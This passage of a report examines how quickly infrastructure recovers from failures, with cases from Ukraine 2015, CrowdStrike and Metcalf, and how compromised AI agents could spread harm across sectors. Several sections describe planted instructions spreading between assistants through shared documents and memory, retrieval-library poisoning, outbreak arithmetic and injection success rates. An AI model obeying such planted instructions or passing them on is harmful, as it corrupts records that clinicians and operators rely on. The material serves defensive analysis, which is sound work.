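In January 2014 a chemical used to process coal leaked into the Elk River in West Virginia, just upstream of a water plant. Officials told about 300,000 people not to drink the water or wash in it. They lifted the order district by district, starting after four days and finishing after about nine. Residents had to flush their own taps and water heaters, and many noticed the chemical's smell for some time afterwards.

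Flushing moves the chemical somewhere else. In July 1988 a lorry driver emptied 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate, a treatment chemical, into the wrong tank at a waterworks near Camelford in England, and it reached the taps of about 20,000 people. The water authority flushed the pipes into local rivers, which killed tens of thousands of fish. It didn't tell the public what had happened for about two weeks, and by then people had drunk the water. They and the authorities have disagreed ever since about whether it caused lasting illness. A prompt warning, with blood samples from the people who drank the water, might have settled the question.

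### Ukraine in 2015: power back in hours, control in months

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations. Around 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, staff watched the attackers move the cursor across the screen.

The equipment that carries the power was undamaged. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had electricity again within about six hours.

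Repairing the control systems took far longer. The attackers had wiped many of the companies' computers. They had also overwritten the built-in software of the devices that passed commands from the control room to the substations, so the companies had to replace those devices. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully operational, and workers had to operate some breakers by hand.

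Customers had power again that evening, but the companies would have found a second attack or a bad storm in January harder to deal with than the first attack. The quick recovery also depended on staff who knew how to run the substations manually. A more automated company with fewer field crews might have had the same damage and a much longer blackout.

### Restarting a grid after a total blackout

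The Ukrainian companies could reconnect their customers quickly because the national grid was still running. If the whole grid goes down, most power stations can't restart alone, since they need electricity for their own pumps and fans. In a black start, operators begin with a few stations that can, often hydroelectric plants, and use them to start others.

They have to reconnect customers in small groups. Suppose the first plant can produce 200 MW and has an inertia constant of 4 seconds. If they connect 10 MW of demand, 5% of the plant's capacity, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.38 Hz a second, by the formula used earlier for a loss of generation. The plant has to raise its output at once to stop the fall. The first groups also draw more power than usual, because after several hours without power, every refrigerator and heater switches on together.

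As more plants start, operators build several small grids and join them. Before closing the switch between two grids, they have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current, or a surge could damage generators. A compromised agent and any controller whose settings it could have changed must stay disconnected throughout.

On 28 April 2025, a fault blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal, with no sign of a cyber attack. Spain's operator used hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco to get the transmission grid running again in about 16 hours. A grid that couldn't draw power from its neighbours would probably take longer to restore, as would one whose operators couldn't trust the readings on their screens.

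### Replacing damaged equipment

Replacing wrecked equipment can take much longer than restoring power. Large transformers, which change the voltage between power stations, long-distance lines and cities, are usually built to order. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks (about two and a half years), and at 144 weeks for those that connect a power station to the grid.

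Customers may notice nothing during the wait. In April 2013, gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California, but the operator rerouted the power and avoided a blackout. Repairs took 27 days. The transformers had leaked their cooling oil and overheated, and the operator could repair them. A transformer with a burnt-out core might have needed replacing.

After an attacker destroys a transformer, the danger is that another fails before the replacement arrives. Suppose two transformers supply a city, either can carry the full load, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If one is destroyed and takes 128 weeks to replace, the city depends on the other for that time, and the chance of losing it too is about 2.4%. If the utility keeps a spare and can install it in four weeks, the chance is under 0.1%. A spare costs millions of dollars and may never be needed,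 so utilities often share them.

Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that AI can exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while companies running critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from an attack. Siemens Energy sells equipment and security services to those companies, and he gives no data to support his estimate of months. The Ukrainian case supports that estimate for restoring control systems, but not for restoring the power supply.

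### How long repair has taken

None of the cases below involved a compromised AI agent, and one or two cases can't show what is typical for a sector. Durations run from the event unless the table gives another starting point.

| Sector | Case | Kind of failure | Service or money back | Rest of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Knight Capital, 2012 | Software fault | Trades in six stocks cancelled within a day | Other trades stood, and Knight bore the loss |
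| Trading | Poly Network, 2021 | Crypto theft | Nearly all within about two weeks | Little remained |
| Trading | Bitfinex, 2016 | Crypto theft | Most of the coins seized after five and a half years | Some never recovered |
| Medicine | Synnovis, 2024 | Ransomware, loss of service | Near normal after 16 weeks | Still informing patients about stolen data after two years |
| Medicine | Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware, loss of service | Most pharmacy claims in about two weeks | About nine months for the main claims service |
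| Medicine | Newfoundland, 1997–2005 | Laboratory error, wrong results | No service was lost | Inquiry reported about four years after discovery |
| Water | Braham, 2026 | Cyber attack on controllers | Plant restarted 90 minutes after staff found the fault | No public figure |
| Water | West Virginia, 2014 | Chemical spill | Four to nine days | Smell lasted longer |
| Power | Ukraine, 2015 | Cyber attack on control systems | About six hours | More than two months for the control centres |
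| Power | Spain, 2025 | Grid failure, no attack | About 16 hours | No comparable figure |
| Power | Metcalf, 2013 | Gunfire | No blackout | 27 days |

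## When one supplier or model fails in many places at once

The repairs described so far mostly depend on one firm, hospital or utility being in trouble while the others work normally. A town with a broken controller can borrow an engineer from the next town, and a hospital that can't run blood tests can send patients elsewhere. If one fault hits all of them in the same week, they may be unable to help each other.

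No public case shows a compromised AI agent causing a shared supplier or model to fail in many places at once. The evidence comes from simulations, calculations and incidents that involved no attacker, most importantly the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

### How a local compromise becomes a wider one

| What the agents share | How the harm spreads | Are the other agents compromised? |
|---|---|---|
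| A model | A poisoned update reaches every customer | Yes |
| A data feed | One false headline reaches every reader | No |
| A tool supplier | Whoever controls the tool gains the rights of each agent that uses it | Yes |
| Messages | One agent passes a planted instruction to the next | Yes |
| A record or library | Later readers trust a false entry and copy it, as clinicians do with old notes | Only if it contains an instruction they follow |

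Cleaning the affected agents can stop an instruction that passes between them, but it can't stop a false headline. Wang and Saxena argue that when agents spread harm while working normally, the shared channel itself needs controls, such as trading pauses or checks on where a record came from.

Agents often share several of these things at once. Of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 14 read news and 12 used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. *TradingAgents*, the most popular design, now uses the newer GPT-6 Sol by default, so its users still share a model unless they change the setting. In the simulated market described earlier, a few hundred agents using the same model and reading the same headline were enough to cause a crash.

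A shared library of texts can be as easy to corrupt as a news feed. In a study that Wang and Saxena cite, adding five passages to a library of millions of texts controlled the answer to a chosen question 90% of the time.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

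They also cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters is equally correlated, a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that n of them are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two forecasters' errors (this ρ has nothing to do with the recoverable share of harm). A result of 1.4 for ten forecasters implies a correlation of about 0.68. At that level, even 100 forecasters would be worth only about 1.5.

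A hospital that asks three models to check a recommendation may therefore get the same wrong answer from all three. But these figures concern ordinary mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured well how often one planted text fools several different models, and Wang and Saxena list this as an open problem.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested whether a planted instruction can spread between assistants that never communicate directly. The researchers invented 36 settings, such as a software team or a group planning a party, each with 3 to 12 people. Each person had their own assistant with a private memory, and the only link between the assistants was the documents that people gave each other.

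To spread, the instruction had to enter one assistant's memory from a document, reappear in a document that assistant wrote later, and enter the memory of the next assistant that read that document. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, it reached 60–80% of the assistants and persisted through up to eight hand-offs.

The main version of the attack needed each assistant to contact the attacker's server, so blocking unapproved outside connections stops that version. Without the server, the instruction degrades at each hand-off because assistants summarise and paraphrase what they read.

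Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents governed by one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. A hospital can block unapproved connections for its own agents, and could require a pharmacy to do the same if they had agreed on rules. It can't impose this on a stranger's agent that sends it a document.

### When an outbreak grows

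Epidemiologists predict whether a disease will spread from the number of people each patient infects. Wang and Saxena apply the same idea to agents:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of agents that read each compromised agent's output, and p is the chance that a reader follows the planted instruction and passes it on. An outbreak can keep growing only if R is above 1.

Suppose 20 other agents in a hospital group read each agent's notes, and the instruction takes hold in 10.7% of those readers. Each compromised agent then compromises 2.14 others on average (R = 2.14), so one compromised agent leads to about 45 new ones in the fifth round alone. If the group cuts the number of readers from 20 to 8, R falls to 0.86, and one compromised agent leads to an average of about six others in total before the spread stops.

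The 10.7% is the success rate of planted instructions against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant of three leading models in a test that Wang and Saxena cite. It probably overstates p, because an agent can follow an instruction without passing it on. An outbreak is not certain even when R is above 1. Wang and Saxena put the chance that one compromised agent starts a lasting outbreak at 85% with 20 readers, but only 14% with 10, where R is 1.07.

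The number of assistants that read an instruction can affect its spread more than the model they run on. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. If each document went to a different reader, an instruction would have to survive more than 83% of hand-offs to reach a growing number of assistants in the quietest settings, but only 22% in the busiest.

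Cleaning compromised agents slows an outbreak, but the same instruction can compromise a cleaned agent again. *AgentWorm* (2026) models agents with five contacts each, whose owners clean 5% of compromised agents in every round. Using success rates from its experiments, it puts the spread at 21 to 32 times the level at which an outbreak would die out. By the same formula, owners would have to clean between 66% and 81% of compromised agents in every round to end the outbreak. That seems unrealistic in a hospital that may need weeks to notice its first compromised agent.

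### One faulty update and 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. No attacker was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this didn't help the machines that had already crashed. Somebody usually had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete a file. At 15 minutes a machine, a hospital with 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians would need about 62 hours of non-stop work. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online ten days after the update.

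| | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals studied | More than half of the affected services within six hours, about 8% after more than two days |
| Finance | Large exchanges kept trading, but some bank staff and customers couldn't log in | Mostly within a day |
| Water and power | No widespread loss of supply, though some office computers crashed | No public figures |

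The hospital figures come from researchers at the University of California San Diego, who scanned hospital networks from the internet. They couldn't confirm the cause of every failure, and CrowdStrike disputed their findings. It is still plausible that hospitals had more trouble than exchanges, because a hospital has Windows computers on every ward, while an exchange runs on a few data centres with technicians on site. Most pumps and switches depend on controllers that don't run Windows.

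A supplier could withdraw a faulty AI model more quickly. If the model runs on the supplier's own computers, the supplier can return all customers to the previous version without visiting their sites. But whatever the model wrote in patients' records or agents' notes would stay there, and each customer would have to find it.

Releasing updates in stages, which CrowdStrike adopted after the outage, might also help less with a faulty AI model. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of its customers, about 85,000 machines might have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. A small change in an AI model's medical advice might go unnoticed at that stage.

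### What each sector needs from the others

Hospitals, exchanges and water pumps all need electricity. Many power stations need water for cooling, and most of them take it from rivers, lakes or the sea. The Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona instead uses treated sewage from the Phoenix area, so a long failure at the sewage works could affect the power supply.

In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas showed how such failures combine. More than 4.5 million homes lost power. Some power cuts affected equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse, although frozen equipment contributed more to it. Pipes burst and pumps stopped, and authorities told about 14 million people to boil their water. One Austin hospital lost water pressure and had to move some patients.

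A fallback lasts only until the first supply it depends on runs out. Suppose a hospital has generator fuel for 96 hours and gets its water from a tower that holds 12 hours' supply. It can keep the lights on for four days, but after 12 hours it can't provide dialysis or sterilise instruments normally. The water company could send someone to run the pumps from a portable generator, but if the phone masts have batteries for only six hours, it may struggle to reach its staff after that.

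Fallbacks can also fail because too many organisations choose the same one. For example, one fuel company may have promised emergency deliveries to every hospital in a city. Similarly, if 300 hospitals drop a compromised AI supplier on the same morning and switch to its main competitor, the competitor may not have enough computers to serve them all.

After a failure in several sectors, a sensible restart order is:

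1. Power stations that can start without outside electricity, along with the gas, water and communications that other stations need.
2. Water and sewage pumps, phone masts and hospitals, beginning with those whose reserves will run out first.
3. Other customers, including exchanges.
4. AI agents, once the ordinary automation works.

Exchanges can wait because closing a market rarely injures anyone. American stock markets closed for two days during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Some payment systems are more urgent, since people need to buy food and fuel.

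Staff should correct the shared records first, then restore the agents that read them, and only then let the agents exchange messages. If a clinic reconnects a clean agent while a neighbouring clinic's agent still carries the planted instruction, the next letter between them may pass the instruction back to the clean agent.

### Why one operator may not see the common cause

Each organisation sees only its own share of the harm. A hospital that reviews 25 cases a day would take more than 13 years to review the 123,000 needed to detect a rise in serious errors from 2% to 2.1%. If 200 such hospitals used the same model and pooled their results, they would reach that number in 25 days.

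The logs may not help a single operator either. When several agents share a task, each may log only its own part, and some tools run where the agent's owner can't monitor them, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out.

An operator can measure the spread correctly among its own agents and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an illustrative example with two groups of agents. The table shows how many other agents each compromised agent compromises on average.

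| | In group A | In group B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in group A | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One agent in group B | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Suppose a hospital runs group A and a pharmacy runs group B. Each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other in its own group, so both owners might expect the problem to fade. But the groups keep reinfecting each other. The growth per round for the two groups together is the larger solution of

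x² − 1.20x + 0.1175 = 0

which is about 1.09, so the outbreak grows by 9% a round. If the hospital and the pharmacy halved the spread between them in both directions, the figure would fall to 0.88 and the outbreak would die out.

To find such links, someone has to collect reports from many organisations. In November 2026, CISA changed its incident form so that organisations describe attacks in standard terms, which makes it easier to connect incidents that seem unrelated (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). Reporting is still voluntary for most organisations outside the federal government.

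### Who has to report a compromised agent

The table compares the main reporting duties as of December 2026. DORA is the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms. NIS2 is an EU cybersecurity directive that covers larger hospitals and utilities through national laws. HIPAA is the US health privacy law, and CIP-008 is a mandatory security standard for the North American grid.

| Sector and rule | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | Compromised agent, no outage |
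|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, EU: DORA | Major computer incident affecting critical services | 4 hours after classifying it as major, at most 24 after discovery | National financial regulator | Yes, if it meets the criteria for a major incident |
| Health, US: HIPAA | Breach of patient data | 60 days after discovery | Patients and the health department | Only if it exposed patient data |
| Water, US: public notice rule | Serious, immediate risk from drinking water | 24 hours after learning of it | Customers and the state regulator | Only if the water may be unsafe |
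| Power, US: CIP-008 | Compromise or disruption of important grid control systems | 1 hour after confirming it | The industry's security centre and CISA | Yes, if it compromised such a system |
| Power, US: Form DOE-417 | Cyber event that could affect the grid's reliability | 6 hours, or 1 hour if it interrupts operations | Department of Energy | Yes, if it could affect reliability |
| Health, water and power, EU: NIS2 | Actual or possible severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours after discovery | National authority or cyber team | Yes, if it could cause such harm |

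American water companies have no general federal duty to report a cyber attack, but some states require reports. Since December 2024, Minnesota has required public bodies, including cities, to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers of the most powerful general models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Neither duty covers a compromise that has caused no serious harm.

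In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA, would cover all of these sectors, but it isn't in force. According to MeriTalk, CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still under review on 11 November. The government does not appear to have published it since. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) says the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027.

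Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, organisations would have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Most small organisations would be exempt. The proposal covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, so it would not apply to Braham, with about 1,700.

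Reporting rules treat similar attacks differently. If someone uses stolen keys to control an agent at a European bank, the bank may have to report it under DORA even if every service keeps running, because an intruder has gained access. It is less clear whether the bank would have to report a planted instruction, since the attacker never logged in. On the American grid, CIP-008 would cover a compromised agent inside an important control system, but perhaps not one in the office that gives bad advice to the system's operators.

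The false guideline on enoxaparin would probably fall outside HIPAA, because the attacker changed a medical document without seeing any patient's data. CIRCIA looks more likely to apply. National Law Review lists a substantial loss of integrity among the events that trigger CIRCIA reporting, and altering a guideline that doctors rely on could well qualify. But the 72-hour reporting period would start only when the hospital had reason to believe that an attack had happened, so a hospital that recorded each bleed as a known side effect of the drug would have nothing to report.
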